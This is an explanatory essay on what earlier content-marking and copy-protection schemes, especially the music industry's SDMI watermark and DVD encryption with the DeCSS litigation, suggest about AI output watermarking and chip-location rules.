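# What earlier content-marking and device-tracing schemes predict about AI provenance rules and AI chip tracking

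## What a marking scheme is and how past ones can support a forecast

A marking scheme lets someone tell where a thing came from or what people may do with it. By the end of the thirteenth century, paper makers had begun using watermarks to distinguish one maker's paper from another's. Digital schemes arrived in the 1990s, as perfect copies became easy to make and the music, film, book and software industries grew worried about large-scale copying. *Information Hiding* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1999), a survey from the University of Cambridge, counted 2 publications on digital watermarking for 1992 and 103 for 1998.

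Two current efforts revive the idea. Lawmakers in the European Union, some US states and elsewhere want companies to mark what their AI systems produce, so that others can recognise it as machine-made. One proposal for enforcing export restrictions on advanced AI chips is location verification, which means checking whether an exported chip is where its licence says it should be. Neither effort has a long record, so much of the evidence about how they might fare has to come from older schemes.

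### The parts of a scheme

A complete scheme has six parts. The first three are the thing marked, such as a song, a printed page or a chip; the mark; and a detector, which is the device, program or person that decides whether the mark is present. The fourth is a secret, usually a cryptographic key, that stops outsiders from reading, forging or erasing the mark at will. The last two parts are social. They are an obligation on some party to take part and a sanction if that party does not.

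Petitcolas and colleagues describe the technical half of a marking scheme as two functions. Marking takes an image I, a key K and a mark M and returns a marked image Ĩ (I × K × M → Ĩ). Detection takes the key and a copy that may have been damaged, and returns either the mark or some measure of confidence that the mark is there. Some detectors also need the original image, and some give only a yes or a no. The most useful detectors, which are also the hardest to build, recover the whole mark from the copy and the key alone. The designer should assume that the attacker knows the method, so that security depends only on the key, a rule Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for ciphers in 1883.

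The social half of a marking scheme determines whether anyone uses the technical half. In the late 1990s the consortium behind the DVD asked for proposals for a copy-control mark. Home videos would carry no mark, television broadcasts one meaning "copy once only", and commercial films one meaning "never copy", and consumer recorders would follow these marks. The plan needed a detector in every recorder, but a recorder that blocks copying is worth less to its buyer than one that copies anything, so a manufacturer has no commercial reason to fit the detector unless a law or a licence obliges it to.

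Bills on AI output often omit part of this social half. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) coded 43 US and EU bills and laws from January 2022 to January 2025, seven of them enacted, by the content covered, the uses covered, who must do what, the technical means, the properties required, and the penalties. Fourteen of the 43 put a duty on the companies that provide models, 26 put one on the people who use them, and 22 mention no penalty.

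### Four kinds of mark

An added mark is one that somebody deliberately puts into an item. The main example is the modern watermark, which is information hidden in the content itself that its designers intend to be imperceptible and hard to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a watermark usually takes the form of a slight bias in word choice and style in text, and a faint pattern over the pixels in images and video.

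An attached record travels beside the content. Its modern form is the signed record of origin, which is data attached to a file with a cryptographic signature, stating what made or edited the file. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI and Sony. If anyone tampers with the record, the signature no longer verifies, so a signed record is much harder to fake than a watermark. It is also easier to lose, because some social media sites drop such data when a user uploads a file. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, add that a valid record shows who vouched for the file but does not prove the content true, so the reader still has to decide whether to believe the signer.

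Other traces arise by themselves. The drum inside a laser printer turns at a slightly uneven speed and leaves light and dark bands on the page. Engineers at Purdue University measured such flaws in printed letters and identified 11 of the 12 printer models they tested, according to Purdue News' *Printer forensics to aid homeland security, tracing counterfeiters* (2004). Such a trace exists without anyone's cooperation, but no one can guarantee it, and changing the cartridge after printing the page broke the link. To fix this, the Purdue team made the printer add faint bands of its own, replacing what they called an intrinsic signature with an extrinsic one. Cameras also have a natural trace, the sensor fingerprint, which is a noise pattern that the sensor leaves in its pictures. Schemes that rest on natural traces lack three of the six parts, since they have no secret, no obligation and therefore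 no sanction.

An encryption lock scrambles the whole work so that only a device with the right key can play it. A lock is not strictly a mark, but it belongs here because film companies used locks for the same purpose as copy-control marks, and because a lock has all six parts. The key is the secret, and a manufacturer obtains it by accepting a licence that lists what its device must refuse to do.

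"Fingerprint" has at least three meanings in this field. Petitcolas and colleagues use it for a hidden serial number that identifies a customer. Young and colleagues use it for an identifier that a program computes from a file and looks up in a database, without adding anything to the file. In "sensor fingerprint," the word has a third meaning.

### Blocking, tracing and how schemes fail

A blocking scheme makes a device refuse to play, copy or run something, while a tracing scheme doesn't prevent use but lets an investigator find the source later. The same watermark can do either job, depending on whether a recorder reads it as "never copy" or a publisher reads it as a serial number identifying the customer who leaked the file.

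A blocking scheme puts a detector, and usually a secret key, into every device on sale, including those that attackers buy. A tracing scheme can keep both with the investigator, so a person who tries to strip the mark cannot easily tell whether the attempt worked. But tracing deters only people who fear being investigated, and customers who pool their differently marked copies can damage the serial numbers.

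An oracle is a detector that outsiders may query, learning only yes or no. It gives attackers feedback they could not get from a private detector, and Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before they open a detector to the public. When Gowal, Bunel and colleagues described Google's image watermark in *SynthID-Image* (2025), only trusted testers could use its verification service. California's 2024 law on AI transparency, by contrast, requires providers to offer a detection tool that anyone can use.

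A robust mark is designed to survive copying and compression, while a fragile mark is designed to break when the object is altered, so that the damage reveals the change. Petitcolas and colleagues require that removing a robust mark be infeasible without also destroying the object. Gowal and colleagues use "robustness" more narrowly, for survival under everyday changes such as compression and resizing, and treat resistance to deliberate removal or forgery as a separate property, security. A mark can be very robust in this narrower sense and still have poor security, so a high robustness score is little evidence that the mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

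A class break is one successful attack that defeats every copy or device of the same kind. Security writer Bruce Schneier uses hotel door locks as an example in *Class Breaks* (2016). Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and opening one does not guarantee opening the next. A design flaw in an electronic lock may let one person make a card that opens every door, then publish software that lets unskilled people do the same. Marking schemes are vulnerable to class breaks whenever many devices share a key or design.

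The usual remedy for a leaked key or a compromised device is revocation, which withdraws trust from it so that later content or checks reject it. Revocation mostly affects what happens afterwards. For signed records, whoever keeps the list of trusted signers has to update it after each incident. Watermarks are harder to manage. Gowal and colleagues point out that the company has to keep detecting marked images once they are in circulation, so it can improve its detector at any time but cannot recall marks it has already released. Several versions then run side by side, and a weakness in an old one may persist.

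### False alarms

A detector can also fail without an attacker. Its false alarm rate is the share of unmarked items it wrongly reports as marked. When marked items are rare, even a low rate can produce more false reports than true ones.

If 1% of a million items carry a mark, a detector that catches 90% of marked items and has a false alarm rate of 1% will correctly report 9,000 of the 10,000 marked items and wrongly report 9,900 of the 990,000 unmarked ones. About 48% of its 18,900 reports will be right. In general, the fraction of reports that are right is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of items that carry a mark, t is the share of marked items that the detector catches, and f is the false alarm rate.

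The formula shows two ways to make a larger share of reports correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the level at which Gowal and colleagues test their image watermark, leaves 990 false reports against the same 9,000 true ones, so 90% of reports are right. Raising the marked share of content to 10% does about as well with the original detector, giving 90,000 true reports against 9,000 false ones. A detector that is useless when few people mark their content can therefore become useful without any technical change if more people mark theirs.

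Showing that a false alarm rate is low takes many tests. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 unmarked items would still produce no false alarms 37% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 items to bring that chance below 5%. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a watermark for language models, reports a test on one million unmarked Wikipedia passages in which the detector's error rate stayed in line with its stated threshold. Such tests are needed even though a watermark in theory comes with a statistical guarantee on false alarms. The guarantee holds on average over random keys, but *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) notes that in practice a provider draws one key and uses it on everything, so the false alarm rate for that key has to be measured.

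### Survival, adoption and legal force

A scheme survives if it still serves its purpose against people who want it gone, even if it has sometimes been broken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares watermarks and metadata to the fingerprints police collect, which are useful even though criminals can tamper with or remove them. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim to make the important attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

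Any judgement about whether a marking scheme will survive therefore has to specify who is attacking it and what it is for. Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers such as states to defeat even the best versions of signed records, watermarks and database matching, though the same tools may hold up against hobbyists. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that AI watermarks are poor at proving where a single item came from but better at measuring how much synthetic content a platform carries, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to follow a disease through a town. The false-alarm example supports this. Most of the detector's flags were wrong, but an analyst who knows that it flagged 1.89% of the items, and knows both error rates, can still compute the true marked share as (1.89 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 1%.

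Adoption means the share of devices or content that a scheme covers, so a large count alone can mislead. Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, but calculating adoption also requires counting pictures from companies that opt out and from models that people run on their own machines. The absence of a signed record is reason to suspect a file if nearly all genuine files carry one, but it is almost no evidence if few do.

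Legal force comes in four kinds:

- A statute can impose a duty, for instance on AI companies to mark their output.
- A licence can impose a condition, so that a manufacturer who wants a patent or a decryption key must build in the restrictions that come with it.
- An anti-circumvention law forbids people to break a technical protection or to distribute tools for doing so.
- A court can accept a mark as evidence. Petitcolas and colleagues warn that this use implies disclosing the technique in court, which is one more reason to keep nothing secret except the key.

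Legally requiring a mark does not ensure that it will survive. Several laws on AI output call for marks that are permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, which Young and colleagues say is not technically feasible. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues more broadly that policy is moving faster than the tools available to enforce it, and that watermarking could become a symbolic substitute for more demanding regulation.

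### What a handful of cases can and cannot show

Past schemes can guide a forecast because they often succeeded or failed for reasons that had little to do with the particular content. A key stored in millions of devices is exposed whether it protects songs or films, and buyers prefer unrestricted devices in any decade. Even one case can refute a sweeping claim, such as that every mark fails or that a legal mandate is enough. The outcomes of the old schemes are also known, whereas AI watermarks have been in use for only a few years.

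How closely the precedents match AI watermarks is debatable. Susser and colleagues distinguish a traditional watermark, which should be hard to forge because it shows that something is authentic, from an AI watermark, which should be hard to remove because it reveals that something was made by AI. This distinction fits papermakers' marks well. It fits the copyright marks of the 1990s less well, because those also had to survive attempts to remove them by people who had the file, so they are the closer precedent. AI watermarks do have an advantage over them, since an AI company can embed a watermark while generating the content, whereas the owner of an existing recording could only add one afterward.

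None of this is proof. The cases are few, and the well-documented ones are not a random sample of all the schemes that have been tried. Opponents also adapt. Schneier compares class breaks with floods, which strike a whole neighbourhood at once, but notes that attackers, unlike floods, study the defences and adjust.

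## The music industry's watermark for players, 1998 to 2001

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was the music industry's attempt to hide a watermark in every new song and put a detector in every portable player. Record labels, electronics makers, software firms and internet providers worked on it from the end of 1998 until May 2001, when they stopped without agreeing on the part that would have blocked copies.

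The companies came together in response to the threat of MP3, a format that compresses a song into a file small enough to send over the internet and does not restrict copying. *Method to Their Madness* (Levy, 2000), a law review article, put the number of MP3 files on the web at about 500,000 and reported speculation that more than 90% of those in circulation lacked the copyright owner's permission. In 1998 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the US labels' trade body, asked a court to stop Diamond Multimedia from shipping a pocket MP3 player called the Rio, and lost. On 15 December 1998 the RIAA brought together more than 100 music and technology companies to form SDMI.

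By September 2000 the forum had more than 200 members, according to an open letter from its director, Leonardo Chiariglione, reprinted in BetaNews' *Help Wanted* (2000). Chiariglione, an engineer, had also led the standards group behind MP3. Salon's *Whatever happened to SDMI?* (2002) reported that members paid $20,000 a year, but SDMI's founding principles let each member choose whether to adopt the resulting standards.

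### One song, two marks

The members agreed on a specification for portable players in June 1999, four months after their first meeting. It set security requirements and let each company choose its own compression and encryption. The harder problem was the music people already owned. In a memoir of the project, *Opening Content Protection*, Chiariglione recalls that customers had bought hundreds of millions of CD players and billions of CDs, all unprotected, and expected to keep listening to them. At a meeting in London in May 1999, the members therefore decided to restrict only new music. Players then needed a way to tell new songs from old ones, and because nobody could add a mark to discs already sold, the mark had to go into the new songs.

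The plan had two phases. In Phase I, players would accept every file, MP3s included, while labels began putting a robust watermark into new releases. SDMI chose a watermark from Aris Technologies, later Verance. In Phase II, players would also check new songs for unauthorized compression. The robust watermark would also signal owners of Phase I players to upgrade. Harvard's *SDMI*, an overview from early 2000, explains that owners who declined the upgrade could keep playing unprotected music but not the new protected releases.

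Under the finished scheme, a label would add two marks to a new song before pressing the CD. The robust mark survives compression, and the fragile mark is destroyed by it. A buyer could use the CD in a computer running compliant software without trouble, because both marks would be intact. If the buyer turned the track into an ordinary MP3 and a stranger downloaded it, the stranger's compliant player would find the robust mark, which identifies the song as new, then find the fragile mark damaged and refuse to play the file. An old song has no robust mark, so the player would play it without checking for the fragile one. The label's own downloads would also be compressed, but they would be encrypted and carry their own rules.

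This job required both marks. The robust mark showed that a song was new but not whether anyone had compressed it. A missing fragile mark could mean either that someone had compressed a new song or that an old song had never had a mark.

Players had to accept anything without a robust mark so that old music would still play, which also made the scheme easier to attack. An attacker could make a new song look old by erasing its robust mark, without forging a mark or finding a key. An attacker could also leave the robust mark alone and repair the fragile one after compression.

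The specification also limited copying, even from old CDs. Palenchar reported in the trade magazine TWICE that a track copied from a CD to a computer could yield four copies, one for the computer and three for portable devices. Sony printed the rule in the manual for one of its players, which allowed three "check-outs" of each file. The aim was to stop what Jack Lacy, who chaired the working group on portable devices, called the "filling station model", in which one person copies a CD and many others load their players from it. But anyone who wanted more copies could copy the CD again. That took about 35 minutes for a full CD on a computer of the time, so the limit only delayed further copying.

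Phase I was late. Manufacturers who wanted compliant players in shops for the 1999 holiday season had to build them around Verance's watermark, but SDMI did not sign its final contract with Verance until 6 December. The major labels agreed to license the watermark on 20 March 2000. Levy noted that the watermark gave the music no added security until Phase II arrived.

### The public challenge

SDMI had several candidates for Phase II, and in an open letter of 6 September 2000 it invited the public to break them: "Attack the proposed technologies. Crack them." The challenge ran from 15 September to 8 October and covered six technologies. Four were watermarks, and the other two were meant to stop people from separating a track from the CD it came on.

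For each watermark, SDMI supplied three sound files: an unmarked song, the same song with the mark, and a different song with the mark. Contestants had to alter the third file so that the mark was no longer detectable but the song sounded the same. They got no detector and no description of how the mark worked. They uploaded each attempt to an online oracle to learn whether it had passed.

The prize was $10,000 for each technology, shared among the people who broke it. To collect, winners had to sign over their rights in the attack and promise not to disclose it, according to a complaint that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later filed in court (EFF, 2001). EFF had called for a boycott in *Electronic Frontier Foundation ALERT* (2000), arguing that hackers should not help the industry perfect a system that would erode fair use. SDMI still received 447 submissions.

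Nine researchers from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center gave up any claim to the prize so that they could publish. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues report that the oracles accepted their attacks on all four watermarks. They learned a good deal about how the marks worked by comparing marked and unmarked versions of the same song. In one case they learned enough to search the patent records, and found a patent that appeared to describe the method. It belonged to Aris, by then part of Verance. The patent added little technical detail, but it confirmed that they were on the right track and probably identified the company behind the mark. Because patents are public, this watermark could not have depended on keeping its method secret.

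The team made weaker claims about the other two technologies. The oracle for one malfunctioned throughout the challenge, and the other came without any music to study. The later court complaint counts five successful attacks, but the paper claims only the four on watermarks as confirmed. Webster (2001), in *JulienStern.org*, relayed a second team's announcement that it had also defeated all four watermarks.

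SDMI replied that passing the oracle proved little. In Salon's *Cracked or not?* (2000), Matthew Oppenheim, a senior lawyer at the RIAA, pointed out that a hacker could remove a watermark by erasing the music along with it. For an attack to succeed, expert listeners known as "golden ears" therefore also had to find the sound quality acceptable, and the attacker had to repeat the result on other songs. An anonymous insider told Salon that the listeners' standard was whether the altered song sounded better than an MP3 at 64 kilobits per second, a low-quality setting. The insider also complained that two of the three sets of listeners would probably come from the record industry. Oppenheim answered that the listening was blind.

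BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000) reported a provisional tally that Chiariglione gave on 8 November 2000. Three technologies had survived, attacks had defeated two, and a vendor had withdrawn the sixth early on. The judges could not reproduce one of those attacks on other songs. SDMI then paid two entrants $5,000 each for breaking the same technology, according to HITS Daily Double, a music trade publication, and kept all five remaining technologies under consideration. Chiariglione's memoir says that two of the five were broken. The Princeton team's results did not change this count. As the researchers understood it, SDMI no longer considered them entrants because they had declined the prize.

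The watermarks that survived did so narrowly. All three still in the contest had lost to attacks at the oracle stage, according to a Salon report on the judging extracted in Linux Today. Verance's mark survived because the listeners rejected the altered recording by two votes to one. A mark from a company called Blue Spike survived because its attackers could not repeat their success on all three test songs, though they apparently succeeded on at least one. Craver and colleagues concede that people still disputed whether their attacks met the golden-ear standard, although one of the attacks, on a different mark, passed SDMI's listening test.

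How much this dispute matters depends on the standard used to judge an attack. A recording engineer might reject a damaged copy that most people who download free music would accept. In Stereophile's *Claims and Counterclaims in SDMI Hack Challenge*, Scott Craver of the Princeton team proposed asking "whether the sound quality is good enough for the common pirate". That is the better test for a blocking scheme, because an altered file can spread if most listeners accept it. Requiring that an attack be repeatable is more reasonable than applying the engineer's standard, since copiers have little use for a method that fails on most songs, but the attackers had only three weeks and very little information.

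*Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*, which Horns (2000) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list, gives the team's argument that the scheme was weak by design. A real attacker could buy a player and take its detector apart, or use it as an oracle that was faster and more informative than SDMI's. The team blamed the plan to have a device enforce rules against its own owner, and did not conclude that watermarking was useless.

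### The letter, the withdrawn talk and the lawsuit

The Information Hiding Workshop, an academic conference in Pittsburgh, accepted the researchers' paper in February 2001. On 9 April Oppenheim wrote to Edward Felten, the Princeton professor who led the team, this time as secretary of the SDMI Foundation. In the letter, published as *A Copy of the Letter Professor Felten Received from the RIAA* (2001), Oppenheim argued that SDMI had permitted attacks only on its sample files and only during the challenge. He also argued that disclosure would help people remove Verance's mark, which was already in use on DVD-Audio discs. Publishing, he wrote, "would subject your research team to enforcement actions under the DMCA" (the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US anti-circumvention law). Copies went to Princeton's lawyers and to the commander of the Navy laboratory where the conference's programme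 chair worked.

On 26 April, the day of the talk, Felten (2001) read out a statement withdrawing it. Oppenheim then announced that SDMI had never intended to sue. On 6 June EFF sued the RIAA, SDMI, Verance and the US Attorney General on behalf of Felten, seven colleagues and USENIX, an association that had accepted the paper for its August conference. They asked a federal court to declare publication lawful. *Statement by RIAA's Cary Sherman on Felten Lawsuit* (Sherman, 2001) called the suit inexplicable because the RIAA had repeatedly said it would not sue. EFF replied that these denials came only after nearly a month of threatening phone calls and the withdrawal. The wording of the letter supports the researchers' reading of it, whatever the RIAA privately intended.

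The industry promised not to sue over the August presentation, and the paper appeared at the USENIX conference. The Justice Department argued that the case was not ripe and that the threat was not credible. On 28 November 2001 Judge Garrett Brown dismissed the case after less than 25 minutes of argument, according to an EFF release distributed on the Politech mailing list. Felten's team decided not to appeal. In EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), Felten said the researchers would have preferred an enforceable ruling but would take the government and industry at their word. No court ruled that the law allowed them to publish the paper. The threat delayed the technical details by about four months but did little to protect the watermarks, because the team had already announced in October 2000 that it had defeated all four.

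### Why the work stopped

SDMI had suspended Phase II by the time EFF filed its suit. After a plenary meeting in Amsterdam in mid-May 2001, the group said it had found no consensus for any combination of the proposed technologies. Its spokesman, Paul Jessop, told TWICE that a decision needed agreement "pretty close to unanimity". He denied that anyone was talking about dissolving the group, and the members planned to meet again in September. In 2002, Salon described SDMI as a failure.

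The members certainly failed to reach consensus, but that mostly raises the question of why. Their interests differed from the start. According to Levy, labels wanted perfect protection, while technology companies wanted to ship products with "enough protection to keep honest people honest". Decisions required near-unanimity, so a small minority could block them, and without a decision manufacturers could keep selling players that accepted any music.

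Chiariglione's memoir gives a technical reason for the deadlock: the "golden ears", or expert listeners, could hear every proposed mark. The Register's *How the hack SDMI challenge was run* offers some support, relaying a report that SDMI had already eliminated one candidate watermark because listeners could hear it too easily. But Chiariglione had left early in 2001, before the suspension, and audibility had not stopped the members before. Stereophile's *SDMI Watermarking Effort Rankles Engineers* reported that trained listeners could pick out Verance's Phase I mark with nearly 100% accuracy, yet SDMI had chosen it as the least detectable of the contenders and kept it after Phase II collapsed. Sound quality therefore probably contributed to the deadlock but does not fully explain it.

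The break is a weaker explanation than its fame suggests. SDMI continued to consider all five remaining technologies after the challenge, and neither its statement in May nor Jessop's comments mentioned the attacks. The break may still have made manufacturers less willing to pay for a detector that researchers had defeated in three weeks, but there is no direct evidence of that.

The players and files already in use explain more of the scheme's failure. Even a perfect, inaudible watermark would have worked only in compliant players, and Chiariglione acknowledges in his memoir that a buyer could easily turn a marked CD into MP3s for an older player. The restriction would have affected people who bought the new players. Sony built an SDMI player and found that customers wanted assurance that it would play music from any source. The president of Bantam Interactive, a small manufacturer, told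 Salon that the company would not make a player limited to protected music. Meanwhile, tens of millions of people had downloaded file-sharing programs. Talal Shamoon, an executive at InterTrust, an early SDMI member that sold copy-protection technology, said the market had moved under people's feet.

MP3 was already popular when SDMI began, and its continued growth can explain why the effort collapsed in 2001. Every month of delay added players and files outside the scheme, which made the agreement worth less to each company. Labels also began adopting rival protection systems for their own download services, which gave them another reason to stop waiting for SDMI. Levy had defended this competition in 2000, arguing that it would produce better technology than an early common standard. In 2002, Salon found that downloads from one label-backed service did not work with another's software,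 and that neither service's downloads would play on a Rio or an iPod.

Verance's robust mark outlasted SDMI, the forum that chose it. Stereophile's *Verance Reconfirmed as SDMI Standard* reports that SDMI reconfirmed the mark as its standard when it gave up on Phase II, and that more than 40 companies had licensed the mark by then. The mark was also part of DVD-Audio's copy controls, and Verance later supplied the audio watermark that Blu-ray players check for.

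## DVD encryption and its Blu-ray successor

Unlike the record labels, the film studios could build copy protection into every player before the first one went on sale, because nobody owned a DVD player when they began planning for the format in the mid-1990s. They used the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts a film so that only a licensed player can show it. Attackers broke CSS less than three years after the first discs appeared, but people kept buying DVDs for many years.

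CSS, the encryption system used on DVDs, began as a substitute for legislation. *Technical Protection Measures* (Marks and Turnbull, 1999) is an insider account by a lawyer at Time Warner and a representative of Matsushita, the Japanese company behind Panasonic. In the spring of 1996, the studios and the electronics makers proposed a law requiring every digital recorder to look for copy-control data and obey it. Computer companies immediately rejected the proposal because they did not want government designing their products and thought the scheme too insecure to be worth the trouble. They asked for encryption instead, because a machine can fail to detect copy-control data but cannot decrypt a film by accident.

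Matsushita and Toshiba offered an encryption scheme that July. Computer companies found that decrypting a film in software would use nearly all of an ordinary PC's processing power, so the engineers revised the scheme to require less computation. The revision let people watch DVDs on a PC without a special chip, but it also put the secrets of CSS into programs that anyone could install and examine.

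### Who held which key

CSS protected a film with three layers of keys. The studio, or the firm that prepared its discs, chose a title key and a disc key. It encrypted the film with the title key, and the title key with the disc key. It then sent both keys to the licensing body, which was first Matsushita and later the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), a non-profit company set up for the licensees to run. The licensing body encrypted the disc key with the player keys it had assigned to manufacturers. The encrypted disc key was stored in an area of the disc that an unlicensed drive could not normally read.

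A DVD player used its player key to decrypt the disc key, the disc key to decrypt the title key, and the title key to decrypt the film. It also needed the decryption algorithm, which the licensing body kept secret. On a computer, the disc drive and the playback program had to authenticate each other before the drive sent the keys.

Each studio and manufacturer therefore knew only its own keys. But every licensed player had to open every disc, so one leaked player key would be enough to break the protection on the whole DVD catalogue.

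### What the licence required

A manufacturer could lawfully get a player key only by signing a contract. One such contract, DVD CCA's *CSS License Agreement* with the software company InterVideo, charged no royalties, only a yearly administration fee. InterVideo had to keep the algorithms and keys in a locked safe or in encrypted storage, and authorised staff had to sign in and out each time they used them. Only three employees per type of product could see the keys, unless the company gave notice that it was adding more. InterVideo would owe a fixed sum for a serious leak, but the amount is redacted in the public copy. Electronic storage had to be encrypted with at least a 40-bit key, the same length as the CSS keys.

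The contract also dictated what a player could do with a film after decrypting it, and Marks and Turnbull list the rules. A player could have no digital video output, because the industries had not yet agreed on a way to protect one. Its ordinary analogue outputs had to carry a Macrovision signal that spoiled recordings on a video cassette recorder. It also had to refuse to play CSS-encrypted films from recordable discs. Studios could themselves go to court to keep a non-compliant player off the market.

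Region coding shows how far this power reached. A disc sold in one part of the world would not play on a machine sold in another. The studios wanted this because different companies often held the rights to a film in different countries, and because a film might reach cinemas in the southern hemisphere six months after the north, when the DVD was already on sale in the north. Computer makers objected that they could not know where a machine would end up, and a compromise let a computer's owner reset its region, in effect up to 25 times. Region coding had nothing to do with copying, but the studios got it because no one could play their discs without a licence, and the licence could include any term that the three industries would accept.

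The licence was weaker where manufacturers had a reason to implement its rules poorly. Customers liked players that ignored region codes, and Marks and Turnbull acknowledge that some makers' poor implementations led to "widespread flouting" of the system in 1998 and early 1999, though they report better compliance after that. The rules also required software players to be built so that common programmers' tools could not defeat them. *Inside the DVD Procedural Specifications*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argues that no program could meet that standard, since a skilled person with such tools can work out what any program does.

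### The break in 1999

By July 1999 users of Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, were discussing reports that someone had reverse engineered a DVD program. Many of them used Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed DVD player. In late September Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms reverse engineered a licensed player and recovered the algorithm and keys. They wrote DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from a DVD and saves the film as an ordinary file. According to the DVD CCA's president, DeCSS appeared online on 6 October 1999, and its source code followed about three weeks later. Both the program and the source code contained the key assigned to Xing Technology, a licensee that sold DVD software.

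CSS had several weaknesses that made one another worse. Its 40-bit keys allowed about 1.1 trillion possibilities, few enough for ordinary computers to search. The designers had kept the algorithm secret, against Kerckhoffs's rule, so independent cryptographers could not examine it before the launch. Those who examined it in the weeks after the leak found it even weaker than its short keys implied, and people soon worked out many other player keys.

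The licensing body had no practical way to revoke a leaked key. It could have left Xing's key out of the set on new discs, but that would have stopped Xing's customers from playing new films and left every disc already sold unprotected. It would also have been pointless once other player keys were public. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes*, the studios' case against people who had posted DeCSS, federal judge Kaplan (2000) compared the leak to printing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper. A bank can reset its lock, but replacing CSS would have been far more expensive and might have made the players in people's homes obsolete.

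The trial also showed how much work copying took. The studios' expert decrypted *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes, producing a file of several gigabytes. A free program could shrink a film to 650 megabytes, small enough for a blank CD costing about a dollar, but matching the sound to the picture took the expert another 10 to 20 hours. The expert then traded the copy for *The Matrix* with someone from a chat room, and the exchange took about six hours.

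### Section 1201 and the New York case

The main US law against tools like DeCSS is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, the statute that the music industry's lawyer invoked against Felten. Congress passed it to carry out a 1996 treaty, and it contains three prohibitions:

- Section 1201(a)(1) forbids a person to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.
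- Section 1201(a)(2) forbids offering the public tools for circumventing access controls. It covers a tool whose main purpose is circumvention, one with little other commercial use, and one that its seller markets for circumvention.
- Section 1201(b)(1) forbids offering tools that defeat measures protecting a copyright owner's other rights, such as limits on copying.

The law has narrow exceptions for libraries, for encryption research and for reverse engineering that makes programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also exempt groups of users whom the law keeps from lawful uses, but only from the ban on circumventing, not from the bans on tools. Wilful violations committed for profit carry criminal penalties of up to $500,000 or five years in prison for a first offence, and double that for a later one, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2002).

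In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, who had posted DeCSS on the magazine's website two months before. They relied on section 1201(a)(2), so they did not have to show that Corley had copied a film or helped any particular person to copy one. Corley obeyed a preliminary order to remove the program but kept linking to other sites that offered it. By July his site had nearly 500 of these links.

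The defence argued that a cipher with a 40-bit key was too weak to count as a measure that "effectively controls access". Kaplan rejected this because the statute defines an effective control by what it does in ordinary use, and an ordinary user could not watch a DVD without the keys. On the defence's reading, he wrote, the law would protect only measures that nobody could break, and not the ones that needed protection. He also held that the reason for writing DeCSS was irrelevant. Johansen testified that the aim was a Linux player. Even if so, DeCSS ran on Windows and did nothing except decrypt DVDs, and Corley had offered it to the public.

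Corley argued that computer code is speech and that a ban on publishing it therefore had to meet the strictest First Amendment test. The Second Circuit ruled on his appeal in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), on the same day that another federal judge dismissed Felten's suit. The court accepted his first point, that code is speech, reasoning that programmers read code and learn from it, that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that a recipe is speech even though the reader needs an oven to follow it.

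The court did, however, distinguish DeCSS from a recipe, which has no effect until a person reads, understands and follows it, whereas one click makes a program act and can send the results around the world. Code therefore has both an expressive and a functional part. The ban applied to DeCSS because of what it made a computer do, regardless of any information it conveyed to a reader, so the court treated the ban as content-neutral and applied a less demanding test. The ban had to serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Preventing unauthorised access to films was such an interest, and Corley had suggested no less restrictive rule that would still have stopped instant worldwide distribution.

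Critics of this reasoning objected that a program harms nobody until someone decides to use it, so judging it by its function ignores that person's choice. Kaplan had already discussed a version of this objection. He replied that once a tool like DeCSS is public, the only rational assumption is that people will use it, and that each recipient can pass on perfect copies of both the tool and the films. This was a prediction, and the studios had conceded that they had no direct evidence of a specific person decrypting a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet, although pirated films from DVDs were circulating online and advertisements for them had multiplied after DeCSS appeared.

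Links were a harder problem, because a site's owner might remove harmless ones for fear of what the linked pages contained. Kaplan therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible knew the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was illegal, and made the link in order to spread it. The Second Circuit upheld the order against Corley without deciding whether the test had to be so strict. It also rejected the claim that the law abolished fair use, the rule that lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism. The court reasoned that a critic could still quote dialogue or film the screen with a camcorder, and that fair use had never guaranteed the best possible copy. The judges said they had to choose between "two unattractive alternatives", impairing some communication or tolerating some decryption, and left the policy to Congress.

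### Trade secrets in California and an acquittal in Norway

In California, the DVD CCA relied on a different law, trade secret law. On 27 December 1999 it sued Andrew Bunner and others for publishing its trade secrets, and a trial judge ordered them to stop. The outcome of the case depended on whether the information was still secret. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) gives the chronology. In November 1999 the film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters demanding that sites remove DeCSS, and about 25 sites came down. When the DVD CCA went to court, it had found the program or links to it on at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries, and about 93 were still up. The suit provoked people to spread the code, and some handed out T-shirts with parts of it printed on them.

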